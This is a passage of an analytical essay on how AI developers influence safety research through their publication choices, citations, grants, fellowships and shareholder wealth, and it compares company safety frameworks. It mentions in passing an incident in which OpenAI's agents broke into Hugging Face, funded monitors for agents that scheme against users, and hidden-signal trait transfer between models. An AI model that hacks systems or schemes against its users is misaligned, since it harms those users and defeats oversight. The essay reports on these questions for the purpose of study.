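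Relabeling may also explain part of the decline. Each paper could have only one category, and the definition of alignment included making a system harmless, so a paper on training a chatbot to avoid racist answers could easily count as alignment. Several papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, similarly ended up under alignment and other headings. Anthropic had already put bias under "harmless" in 2021, so its later work on bias is probably hard to find under "ethics".

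When the label for a research topic changes, the subject can change too. Strauss and colleagues complain that bias used to mean errors that affect some groups more than others, but companies increasingly treat it as a matter of the model's personality.

The preference for laboratory work is less specific to companies. The team had two language models sort the testing papers, and only about 15% to 35% of the papers dealt substantively with released systems. The proportions were similar for companies and universities.

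One gap is harder to explain by self-interest. Up to March 2025, the companies had published very little that the classification counted as research on the safety of AI agents. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most company frameworks list loss of control as a danger, so companies can evidently name a danger in their frameworks without publishing much research on it.

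### Do companies favour faults that hurt the product?

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight high-risk subjects. They found 67 company papers (4.4% of the companies' output) and 217 university papers (6.1%). Both groups neglected these subjects, though universities did so somewhat less.

The companies wrote 29.9% of all the papers, but their share varied by subject. The "expected" column gives the number of papers they would have written on each subject if their share had been 29.9% in every one.

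| Subject | Company papers | Expected | University papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24 | 15.6 | 28 | 1.2 |
| Copyright | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 6.6 | 15 | 2.1 |
| *All generative AI* | *1,527* | | *3,578* | *2.3* |
| Behaviour (sycophancy, persuasion, addiction) | 6 | 6.6 | 16 | 2.7 |
| Commercial uses, including hiring | 5 | 6.3 | 16 | 3.2 |
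| Finance | 9 | 13.5 | 36 | 4.0 |
| Medicine | 9 | 18.5 | 53 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 18.2 | 53 | 6.6 |

(The rows add up to slightly more than 67 and 217, probably because some papers match two subjects.)

Accuracy here covers invented facts and coding errors. Companies wrote many more papers than expected only on this subject, and their largest shortfall was on misinformation. We would see this pattern if companies favoured studying faults that hurt their products. A customer who gets code that doesn't run may stop paying, whereas the people misled by a fake news story are usually not the customers who generated it. Without accuracy, the high-risk subjects make up about 3.0% of company papers, against 5.4% of university papers.

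The other rows give the idea less support. The companies published about as much on copyright as expected, although the nearly 30 lawsuits they faced over it in early 2025 gave them a reason to avoid the subject. They also published about as much as expected on sycophancy and persuasion, even though these may keep users coming back. Several of these universities have medical schools and the companies do not, which is a simpler explanation for the gap in medicine.

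All these counts are small, and ten more company papers on misinformation over five years would have closed the gap on that topic. If each paper were an independent draw, the gaps for accuracy, medicine and misinformation would each be 2.5 to 3 standard deviations, which would rarely happen by chance, and the other gaps would be unremarkable. Shares of papers are not independent draws, so this is only a rough guide.

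The search terms are also rough. The medical search used "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would miss a paper that mentioned only doctors and patients. The table combines hiring with advertising and marketing, so it doesn't show how many papers dealt with biased hiring. Leaving out system cards also makes companies look less interested in persuasion than they are, because they often discuss it there. The pattern is a reason to look further at what companies choose to publish, but it doesn't establish a motive.

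### Who gets the citations

Other researchers cite company papers far more than university papers, with averages of 78 and 22 citations per paper. The averages vary widely among companies, from 32 for Microsoft and 72 for Google DeepMind to 131 for Anthropic, 196 for Meta and 278 for OpenAI. The universities' averages range from 17 to 30, so Microsoft's is closer to theirs than to OpenAI's. For safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more total citations than any of the six universities. After allowing for subject, a company paper also had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1%.

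Strauss and colleagues mention in a footnote that their data seem to lack OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, one of the most cited in the field, with about 13,000 citations. The data include only an earlier version, with no citation count. Adding the citations would raise OpenAI's average per paper from 278 to about 480 and the average for all five companies from 78 to 87. The omission therefore makes the companies look less influential than they were. An average is also a poor guide to how often a typical paper is cited, since this one paper had more citations than all 607 from MIT combined.

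Medians are better for that purpose. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) reports them for about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, using data from 1998 to 2022. It groups papers by the funders named in their acknowledgements rather than by author affiliation.

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
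| Public or non-profit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

A typical industry-funded paper had about twice as many citations as a typical paper with other funding. The share of papers with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The influence of industry-funded work on other researchers kept growing, and by 2021 conference papers cited it more often than its share of papers would predict.

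One of Gnewuch and Ruas's weaker claims is that 12% of industry-funded papers had high citation impact, against 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. These percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* papers from a five-year period have at least *h* citations each. It was 570 for industry-funded papers and 893 for papers with other funding, so a paper in the second group needed at least 893 citations to count as high-impact, while one in the first needed only 570. The index also tends to grow more slowly than the number of papers, so dividing by that number favours small groups.

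They also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations and take this to mean that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The share of variation is usually measured by the square of the correlation, which is less than 2% here. A paper's funding source is therefore a poor predictor of its citation count, even though the groups differ on average.

The "greater insularity" in the study's full title is also slight. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers only about 2% more than average, and both other groups favoured their own work more. Industry-funded papers cited slightly newer work, with an average age of 4.8 years, compared with 5.0 for unfunded papers.

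Company papers draw attention even on subjects that companies neglect. In data from Strauss and colleagues, nine company papers on medicine had 1,239 citations, while 53 university papers had 880. Company papers also averaged far more citations per paper on misinformation, finance and behaviour, though not on commercial uses. If a developer published more about misinformation, other researchers would probably read it, so the companies' choice of subjects matters more than their share of papers suggests.

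### Does a citation mean that anyone followed?

A citation records that one paper mentioned another. It doesn't show that the second team chose its subject because of the first. Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, tried to get closer to this by tracing phrases through citations in 166,455 papers. For each phrase and each group of authors, they calculated

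sticking factor = papers that cite a source from the group with the phrase and repeat it ÷ all papers that cite a source from the group with the phrase

If ten papers cite Google papers whose abstracts contain "transfer learning", and four of the ten use the phrase in their own abstracts, Google's sticking factor for that phrase is 0.4. Across all phrases, the sticking factors of Big Tech and universities did not differ significantly. Giziński and colleagues concluded that it is too simple to say Big Tech dominates.

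Their second comparison suggests the opposite. Among phrases that more than one group had used, the same phrase stuck better when it came from a Big Tech paper than from any other group's paper. This result seems more relevant because it holds the idea fixed and changes only who put it forward. But papers that Big Tech and university authors wrote together had the most citations, which makes it harder to say who was leading whom. The data end in 2020, before Anthropic existed, and the list of Big Tech firms doesn't include OpenAI.

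*Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) describes a study by Hagendorff and Meding of 10,000 machine-learning papers from 2015 to 2019. University papers took up fashionable technical terms, such as "convolution", about two years after company papers did. Companies and universities did not differ significantly in their use of words connected with social impact. If the companies now write less about bias than universities do, the difference may be fairly recent.

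One innocent explanation for even a two-year lag is that companies have more computing power, so they can often try a method first, and universities take it up because it works. Many citations only acknowledge a tool. Gnewuch and Ruas give the example of PyTorch, a free software library from Meta. A researcher who cites the PyTorch paper has used the software and need not share Meta's opinions about harm. Similarly, a hospital team that trains a model with RLHF might cite InstructGPT only for the method, and a critic of RLHF would cite it too.

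Tools can also affect what researchers study. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) reviews several well-known papers from 2012 to 2022 that changed what the field worked on, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. These papers usually came with something others could use, such as a benchmark, a way of measuring or a small experiment. The sample is small and hand-picked, as the paper acknowledges, but the observation is plausible. A doctoral student with three years of funding will find it easier to study a problem that already has a test and a free model to run it on. A company that supplies both gives that problem an advantage over others, whether or not it means to.

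People may also choose their employer to suit their interests. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), every participant from a frontier company reported regular discussions at work about AI that improves itself, while academic participants described their institutions as sceptical. Some company participants said "deep believers" often leave universities for frontier companies. If researchers do choose employers this way, companies would publish more on alignment even if managers had no view on what staff should study.

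Citations show that researchers pay attention to company work and that company methods probably spread, but they are weak evidence that companies decide which harms others study. The evidence would be stronger if university papers on a harm became more common after a company had published on it, while papers on similar harms that no company had published on did not.

### Safety and ethics as separate literatures

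The effect of companies favouring "safety" over "ethics" depends on how much the two fields overlap. If the same people worked on both, a shift from one label to the other would change little.

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. Links between the two groups were rarer than chance would produce. Only 16.9% of ethics researchers could be reached from a safety researcher within five co-author links, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random.

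The divide is real, but the headline figure of 83.1% probably makes it look sharper than it is. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had keywords from both fields in their record. The study's separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) combine to give exactly 83.1% if there are only two groups, so the calculation seems to have either left out these mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the fields, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. With shuffled labels the figure is 52.9%, so most of this concentration is to be expected in a network with a few very prolific authors.

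Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, even though most papers ignore the other field. The fields overlap most directly on whose values a model should learn. About a quarter of the papers that joined the two fields' concerns dealt with the reward models used in RLHF, compared with a tenth of the papers that ignored the other field. None of the papers that joined them dealt with robustness against attacks, but a fifth of the others did. These labels need some caution because a language model assigned them, and its agreement with the human coders was only moderate until the coders read its reasons and revised some of their own judgements.

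Much of the recent growth has been in safety papers. Silva used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences up to the end of 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 (roughly 35) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,300), overtaking ethics papers. Of the safety papers, 94% relied on automated measurements. Only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

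Part of this contrast follows from the definitions. The model had to put each paper in one class, and its instructions listed discrimination under ethics, so a paper about racial bias would rarely have counted as safety. The venues that published work on race are better evidence, because they don't depend on those definitions. Of 254 papers that focused on race, 55% came from three ethics conferences that published only 2.5% of all the papers. Papers on race made up about 8% of the work at those conferences and 0.2% at the seven larger ones, so a researcher who reads only the main machine-learning conferences will hardly ever come across the subject.

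Silva's count ends nine months later than Strauss and colleagues' count, but it doesn't separate company authors from university authors, and neither do the counts by Roytburg and Miller or by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. These three counts show that safety research was still growing through 2025 and stayed largely apart from ethics, but they don't show whether companies kept moving away from work on bias.

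### Harms that both groups neglect

*Brainrot* looks at two possible harms of relying too much on chatbots: deskilling, in which people lose abilities they no longer practise, and addiction. A keyword search of leading AI conferences found that 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health. From 2022 to 2025, it found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling. By contrast, one of the two most common subjects was discrimination and hate speech. Companies' published documents on seven model families showed much the same neglect of deskilling and addiction.

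This result counts against the idea that companies keep these subjects off the agenda, because universities write most AI conference papers and have neglected them too. In Strauss and colleagues' data, sycophancy, persuasion and similar behaviour accounted for about 0.4% of both company and university papers, and none of these papers covered addiction or relationships with chatbots.

The subject gets more attention in other disciplines. *Brainrot* draws on work in medicine, psychology and education, including a study in a *Lancet* journal of whether doctors get worse at colonoscopy after working with AI. How much attention the subject gets therefore seems to depend more on a researcher's discipline than on their employer.

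*Brainrot* suggests five causes, which it says are based largely on its authors' impressions. Law already forces companies to deal with discrimination and illegal content. Companies have little commercial reason to tell customers to use a product less. Some harms are easier to identify than others, and researchers like problems on which they can make quick progress. Finally, the paper suggests that industry has captured academic research, because universities follow the companies that have the money, the computers and much of the talent.

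Universities may neglect dependence on chatbots simply because a program can't detect it as easily as a slur, and because companies hold most of the usage records. If capture by companies were the main cause, researchers who don't rely on them for money or models should study dependence more. Doctors and psychologists do, but that could also be because they can observe patients and students directly, which computer scientists usually can't.

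## Who pays for outside research and assessment

A psychologist doesn't need an AI company's help to study patients who depend on chatbots. Running experiments on large models and checking developers' claims about them cost more. Developers fund some of this work, and independent donors fund some. Much larger sums may soon come from people and foundations that own shares in developers.

### Grants from the companies

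In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, a British government fund. The fund totals more than £27 million, so OpenAI supplied about a fifth. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, more than 60 projects received between £50,000 and £1 million each. The institute lists 16 backers, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and several public bodies and charities.

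OpenAI says that its money does not influence selection and only lets the fund support more of the proposals that experts have already vetted. If so, the grant paid for about a dozen average-sized projects that OpenAI had no part in choosing. OpenAI did, however, choose to support a fund for alignment research. A cryptographer or an economist with an idea for keeping AI under human control can apply, while a sociologist who studies biased hiring has little reason to. The institute had picked this subject before OpenAI announced its grant, so OpenAI at most enlarged a programme that already suited it.

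Developers are closer to the choice of projects in the AI Safety Fund, which has had a little over $10 million since late 2023. The money came from philanthropic donors and the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI). An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over management.

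The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that were chosen from more than 100 proposals and shared over $5 million. One is building monitors for agents that scheme against their users, another is using AI to detect disguised biological threats, and several are measuring how much AI helps with cyberattacks. The fund had also invited proposals on synthetic content, such as fake images, but none of the 11 titles mentions it. The Forum describes the review as rigorous but does not name the reviewers.

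Another fund of about the same size supports very different work. In September 2026 Humanity AI (2026), an American grant programme, offered $10 million for community-led projects on education, work and the arts, including projects that "challenge AI that doesn't serve communities". The programme prefers projects that depend on AI models to use open ones. Each fund may attract people who were already doing the work it supports, so the difference between them doesn't show that either has changed anybody's interests.

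### Fellowships

Developers also pay people at the start of their careers. Anthropic planned a pilot fellowship for 10 to 15 people from March 2025. It said that supporting newcomers could speed up progress towards its own safety priorities. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered each fellow $3,850 a week for four months and about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $127,000 in total.

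Each fellow works with a mentor from Anthropic on a project that fits the company's research priorities. The areas included supervising very capable AI, resistance to attacks, models that researchers deliberately misalign to study them, the inner workings of models, and the welfare of AI systems, but not discrimination or dependence on chatbots.

More than 80% of earlier fellows produced papers, and more than 40% received an offer of a full-time job. Anthropic doesn't say how many accepted. For fellows who hope for an offer, the four months are partly a job trial, so it would be natural for them to choose questions that interest their mentors. Their work can still be awkward for the industry. *Subliminal Learning*, a fellowship project, found that language models can pass on behavioural traits through hidden signals in data, which is a concern for companies that train models on other models'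 output.

In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a similar fellowship, to run from September to the following February. Its priorities are broader and include ethics and privacy as well as robustness and the oversight of agents. OpenAI also welcomes social scientists. Fellows receive a stipend and free use of OpenAI's public models but no access to its internal systems. Constellation, which runs a shared workspace in Berkeley, provides desks for both companies' fellows and handles Anthropic's applications. A newcomer who joins one company's programme to avoid the other's outlook may therefore still work alongside largely the same people.

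### Wealth that comes from the companies

These grants are small compared with the wealth that the companies' shares have created. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI and can appoint its board. At the end of 2025, the foundation's shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or about 0.025% of that value.

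Giving has since increased. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) promised at least $1 billion over the following year for medicine, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience". By December the Foundation had approved that much in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *New York Times* report.

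OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the resilience programme, which covers engineered diseases, cyberattacks, the safety of models, and AI's effects on young people. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he writes that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants, over 17 times what OpenAI gave the Alignment Project. He says that OpenAI's early team thought the technical problem of alignment mattered most, but that he and his colleagues now see it as only one part of the task.

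Three of the four areas closely match what company safety frameworks already cover. The exception is young people, where the Foundation wants independent research on how AI affects their learning, development and relationships. Computer scientists and developers have both neglected these questions, and the answers could drive customers away from OpenAI. If the Foundation pays for this research and doesn't interfere with it, that will be good evidence against the claim that developers never fund research on harms to users.

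The choice of researchers matters a lot, but Zaremba doesn't explain how the Foundation will make it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that for an earlier community fund, outside advisers reviewed more than 3,000 applications and the board made the final decisions.

Anthropic's money will reach outsiders by several routes. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) announced one of them in October, a fund holding 5% of the company's shares, which the company will own outright. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values the stake at about $74 billion as of 23 November. However, the fund may do little for outside safety research. Anthropic intends to keep most of its safety research inside the company because the work also has commercial value, and its main example of a use for the fund is helping workers whom AI harms.

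Donations by staff may matter more. About half of Anthropic's employees have pledged shares to charity, and the company adds up to three shares for each one they give. All seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their stakes. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values those promises at $112 billion at the price of the November share sale, but Anthropic describes them in its prospectus as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait longer.

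Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. If the founders kept their promise and just 1% went to AI safety, that would be about $1.1 billion.

### Coefficient Giving and its ties to Anthropic

Coefficient Giving, which has funded AI safety since before Anthropic existed, has so far been a much larger funder than the company funds. Most of its money has come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In November 2025 it gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of the groups that later investigated the attack on Hugging Face. That grant was more than three times the size of the AI Safety Fund. Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that Redwood's kind of work "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy. He also expects that regulators could one day hire the people Coefficient trains, so its choices may affect government as well as research.

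In October 2025, Coefficient acknowledged that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and appealed to other donors to correct its blind spots, as quoted in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* "Concentrated" could mean a third of the field's donations or nine-tenths, which would imply very different degrees of influence. Transformer also has an interest in the subject, since it discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

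Coefficient also has close personal ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor. A spokesperson said Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so as not to profit from it, but did not name the non-profit. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor, works at Anthropic and led the latest revision of its safety framework. He is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

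These ties could create bias in different directions. OpenAI brought in Redwood, whose main backer had invested in OpenAI's closest rival. Someone worried about bias might fear that Redwood would be too hard on OpenAI rather than too soft. The same ties could matter much more in a review of Anthropic.

| Route | Date | Amount | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | 2025–26 | Over £27 million, of which £5.6 million from OpenAI | AI Security Institute, after expert review |
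| AI Safety Fund | Since 2023 | Over $10 million | Fund under Meridian Institute, then Frontier Model Forum |
| Anthropic fellowships | Since 2025 | About $127,000 per fellow | Anthropic |
| OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme | 2026 | Over $130 million in early grants | The Foundation |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | 2027 or later | $112 billion, for all causes | Each founder |
| Coefficient's grant to Redwood | November 2025 | $36 million | Coefficient |

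So far, these figures fit the movement view better than the view that developers bought the agenda. The biggest grant to an outside safety group came from a donor that took up the subject early. The two views will be harder to tell apart once Anthropic's staff start giving, because many of the movement's donors will then work for a developer.

### How money can change an agenda without changing a result

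A funder can change what a field studies even if every researcher it supports is honest and every finding is correct. The simplest way is to choose which work to fund. A team with a grant to measure cyberattacks has less time to study anything else.

Choosing which researchers to fund has slower effects. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "industrial selection" for what happens when an industry picks researchers whose views and methods suit it and then doesn't interfere with their work. Suppose 50 researchers study how models misbehave in the laboratory, 50 study how released models affect their users, and a company funds only the laboratory group. If each funded researcher can then train two successors and each of the others trains one, the laboratory group makes up 67% of the field after one generation and 80% after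 two, although nobody has altered a result or changed their mind.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a similar case in research on drugs for irregular heartbeats, where drug companies supported only the scientists whose methods tended to show that these drugs were safe and effective. Many of those scientists became prominent because of that funding. Prominent scientists often edit journals and review papers, so they also affect research that the industry didn't fund. The effect in the example above would disappear if other donors funded the neglected group equally well, so Coefficient's share of the field matters.

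The prospect of funding can also influence people. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety framework recommends that independent bodies review developers' safety claims and requires that reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. According to Transformer, Karnofsky then pointed out on LessWrong that Anthropic's staff might become important donors to the groups best placed to do the reviewing. A group that gets no money from Anthropic's staff today may still hope for some in 2027, and if it softens a report for that reason, it will probably leave no evidence.

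The donors' wealth also depends on the share price. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links the next wave of safety funding to the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. The article gives a figure of $40 billion a year, but Berger was describing what the new donors might give to all causes, not only safety. Canelakes calculates that when Anthropic's shares fell from about $95 to $87.64 within a few days, its charitable commitments lost $12 billion in value, not counting the founders' pledges. An assessor whose donors hold these shares could therefore reduce its own future income by publishing something that frightens investors.

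### PauseAI US and the groups that go without

Critics who can't get grants may have to stop working, even if no one has answered their arguments. PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most capable models, believes something like this has happened to it. Transformer reports that its executive director, Holly Elmore, has publicly accused Coefficient of not funding the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

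Berger rejects the general charge. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith, adding that he didn't think Coefficient had the same personal stakes in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI as other people did. The founders' transfer of their shares supports him. Coefficient also funded AI safety before Anthropic existed, so it can't have taken up the subject to please Anthropic. But Berger was not replying to Elmore, and none of this explains why PauseAI US gets no money.

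Coefficient still has an interest, because it now advises other donors and looks for people who can give more than $250,000 a year, and Anthropic's staff are obvious candidates. Some of them might object to paying for a campaign to stop their own work. Refusing to fund would count as an act that keeps an issue out, and Elmore clearly wanted the issue raised, so the complaint meets three of the four tests for agenda power.

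There is no comparison with donors who have no ties to any developer. If those donors readily fund groups that want a pause, Elmore's charge becomes more plausible. If they also refuse, the likelier explanation is that donors think such campaigns don't work. Karnofsky has argued for helping companies reduce risk in ways that don't slow them down. A donor who sincerely agrees with him would fund evaluations and not protests, but so would a donor who was protecting Anthropic.

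This dispute doesn't fit the displacement argument, because PauseAI US is at least as worried about catastrophe as Anthropic. Coefficient and Elmore agree about the danger but not about how to respond to it. If money has shaped the agenda here, it has done so by making some responses to catastrophic risk easier to pursue than others. Transformer expects Anthropic's staff to favour evaluations, alignment research and practical governance proposals over groups such as PauseAI, and to give little to groups that oppose regulation.

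### What the evidence from other industries shows

Researchers have measured the effects of industry money in medicine and nutrition. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite reviews showing that studies paid for by drug and medical device makers routinely find the products more effective than other studies do. Scientists funded by the tobacco industry were less likely to find that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer. Reviews of sugar and obesity by researchers with soda industry funding were much more likely to find no clear link.

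These findings come from comparing studies of the same question, so they can't show how often money led researchers to ask a different one. The evidence for that consists mostly of individual cases. Coca-Cola paid for a great deal of research on obesity and lack of exercise, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Lack of exercise and asbestos do harm people, so the research could be entirely sound and still draw attention away from sugar and cigarettes.

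Bak-Coleman and colleagues see the same pattern in research on social media. Facebook argued in its own study that users were more responsible than its algorithm for political polarisation. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted research on labels and prompts meant to stop users from sharing false stories. Such studies may well be correct, but they direct attention to what users do and away from how the companies design their products.

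Companies can also influence research findings without fraud, through choices such as how strict a statistical test to use. Meta's researchers once counted a benefit to well-being as significant at the lenient threshold of *p* < 0.1. In later work with academics on possible harms, the team corrected for testing many outcomes at once. One result was a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. The correction raised its *p* from 0.015 to 0.076, so the team reported no significant effect, although the result would have met the earlier threshold. Correcting for multiple tests is good practice, so the fault may lie entirely with the earlier study.

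O'Connor and Callender (2026), in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, call such methods the "tobacco strategy". O'Connor also co-wrote the paper on technology research, so the two papers are not independent sources. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla made the same comparison in 2021 in "The Grey Hoodie Project", which examined how many computer science professors at a few leading universities had taken money from large technology companies. Callender admires the paper's title but calls the paper dated and its dataset "super small". Even a large dataset of this kind would not show what the professors would have studied without the money.

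The tobacco comparison only partly fits AI safety. Cigarette makers paid for research that made smoking look less dangerous, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic pay people to find out how AI models could go wrong. Alignment research also differs from the asbestos research that cigarette makers funded, though someone who accepts the displacement argument might compare the two. Cigarette makers were pointing to another industry's product, while a study of deceptive models reflects badly on the company that sells them. Grants for work on biological weapons and cyberattacks are closer to the social media cases because they focus on what bad users might do, although several of those projects test the models themselves.

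All of this evidence comes from outside AI safety. It gives good reason to suspect that grants affect what safety researchers study, but does not show how much. Estimating that would require knowing what share of the field's money comes from developers and their shareholders, and what similar researchers study without that money.

The Alignment Project could make that comparison possible. OpenAI's money allowed it to fund more of the proposals that experts had vetted. If the institute ranked those proposals and released the ranking, somebody could compare what the researchers just above and just below the cut-off were studying three years later. The two groups would be about equally good and would have started with similar interests, so a lasting difference would probably be due to the money.

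### Refusing money and keeping donors at a distance

METR, a non-profit that evaluates the dangers of AI models, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It said it is generally much stricter than this in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality.

As worded, the rule would allow a gift from an Anthropic engineer who has no dealings with METR, or from a foundation that holds Anthropic shares. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, goes further and refuses personal donations from anyone who works for a frontier developer. But it accepts money from Coefficient, which shows how hard it is to write a rule that covers indirect ties.

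Other groups have looser rules or no published rules. Epoch AI, which tracks what AI models can do, accepts money from large developers. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI have no published policy on donations from developers' staff. Strict rules also put the groups that adopt them at a disadvantage, because a less careful assessor can accept the money they turn down and use it to hire more people and review more models.

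A public selection panel lets a company give money without choosing the recipients. The Alignment Project does this well, but its panel chooses only among proposals on the fund's subject. The project also isn't fully independent of the industry, since the AI Security Institute, which runs it, has recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

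### The philosophers' letter on disclosure

In the summer of 2026 O'Connor and Callender circulated an open letter asking philosophy journals to make authors disclose their ties to industry. The letter, excerpted in Leiter Reports (2026), describes ties between philosophers and AI companies as "especially common". O'Connor told *Science* that connections between philosophy and industry had grown greatly in five years, according to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026). About 170 people had signed when O'Connor and Callender explained their reasons for the letter on the blog Daily Nous.

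Medical journals have required such disclosures for years, and few of the philosophers who replied objected in principle. Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, said he would be happy for readers to know about it. The difficulty was deciding how much authors should have to disclose. Patrick Lin asked whether an author should report every conference that paid for his travel, and pointed out that a rule for *Science* covers relevant political and religious beliefs but not travel. Callender answered that drug companies had once used trips to Paris and the Bahamas to win over doctors.

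Disclosure also works only if researchers report their funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received money or fellowships from the company, but only 472 papers by independent academics in OpenAlex acknowledge Meta's funding. The comparison is rough because recipients range from students who may publish nothing to professors who may publish twenty papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found that some researchers named a company as their funder but declared no competing interests.

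The most serious objection came from Victor Kumar. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (2026), he supports basic disclosure but thinks the letter's requests go too far in covering close personal relationships with company employees and papers already in print. He also thinks the letter focuses on the wrong bias. He writes that most philosophical work on AI is critical of the technology, partly because journals and grant committees reward people who find ethical problems. He adds that the Mellon Foundation, which prioritizes social justice, has steered humanities research far more than Google has. On this view, a few enthusiasts with industry money make the literature slightly less one-sided.

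Callender replied that the tobacco strategy works even when the industry's research is in the minority. Public and non-profit money paid for most of the work linking cigarettes to cancer, and a handful of scientists still delayed action on climate change. A few convenient papers can have a large influence because legislators and journalists don't read a whole literature and take an average. Kumar answered that professional and social incentives still distort philosophy more, and in the opposite direction.

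Kumar and Callender may both be right, because Kumar describes what philosophers publish and Callender describes what other people do with it. Kumar's list of the subjects philosophers write about includes biased algorithms, surveillance, the loss of skills, artificial companions and the exploitation of workers. Many of these seldom appear in developers' own research. However, philosophers can write about a neglected harm without a grant, while a team that wants to measure the same harm in a large model usually needs one.

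Kumar and Greco also asked what the letter's organisers would want next. Kumar argued that if AI companies really resemble tobacco companies, it makes little sense to stop at disclosure. He feared that journals would start to exclude people. Callender said that he and O'Connor wanted only transparency, and that there were intermediate steps between disclosure and exclusion. The University of California, for example, accepts tobacco money but puts each grant through a special review.

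Funding disclosures help readers judge a paper, but they don't show what research went undone for lack of money. That is the larger concern if funders influence research mainly by choosing which subjects and people to support. Funders could partly fill this gap by publishing the subjects of the proposals they reject. The AI Safety Fund rejected about 90 proposals in its latest round, though even a full list would omit subjects that researchers never proposed because they read the call and saw no point in applying.

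## What is left out and who may look

Company safety frameworks are easier to check for omissions than grant programmes, because the developer has to list the dangers it tracks. Anyone can compare that list with other companies' lists or with the developer's own earlier list.

### What the frameworks track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts the most serious dangers into Tracked Categories, and OpenAI tests its new models for them. Its Research Categories cover abilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly set thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards.

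| Danger | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Threshold | Threshold |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No formal threshold | Threshold |
| Models that work against their developers | Research | Threshold | Provisional threshold |
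| Persuasion and manipulation | Neither | No threshold | Threshold |
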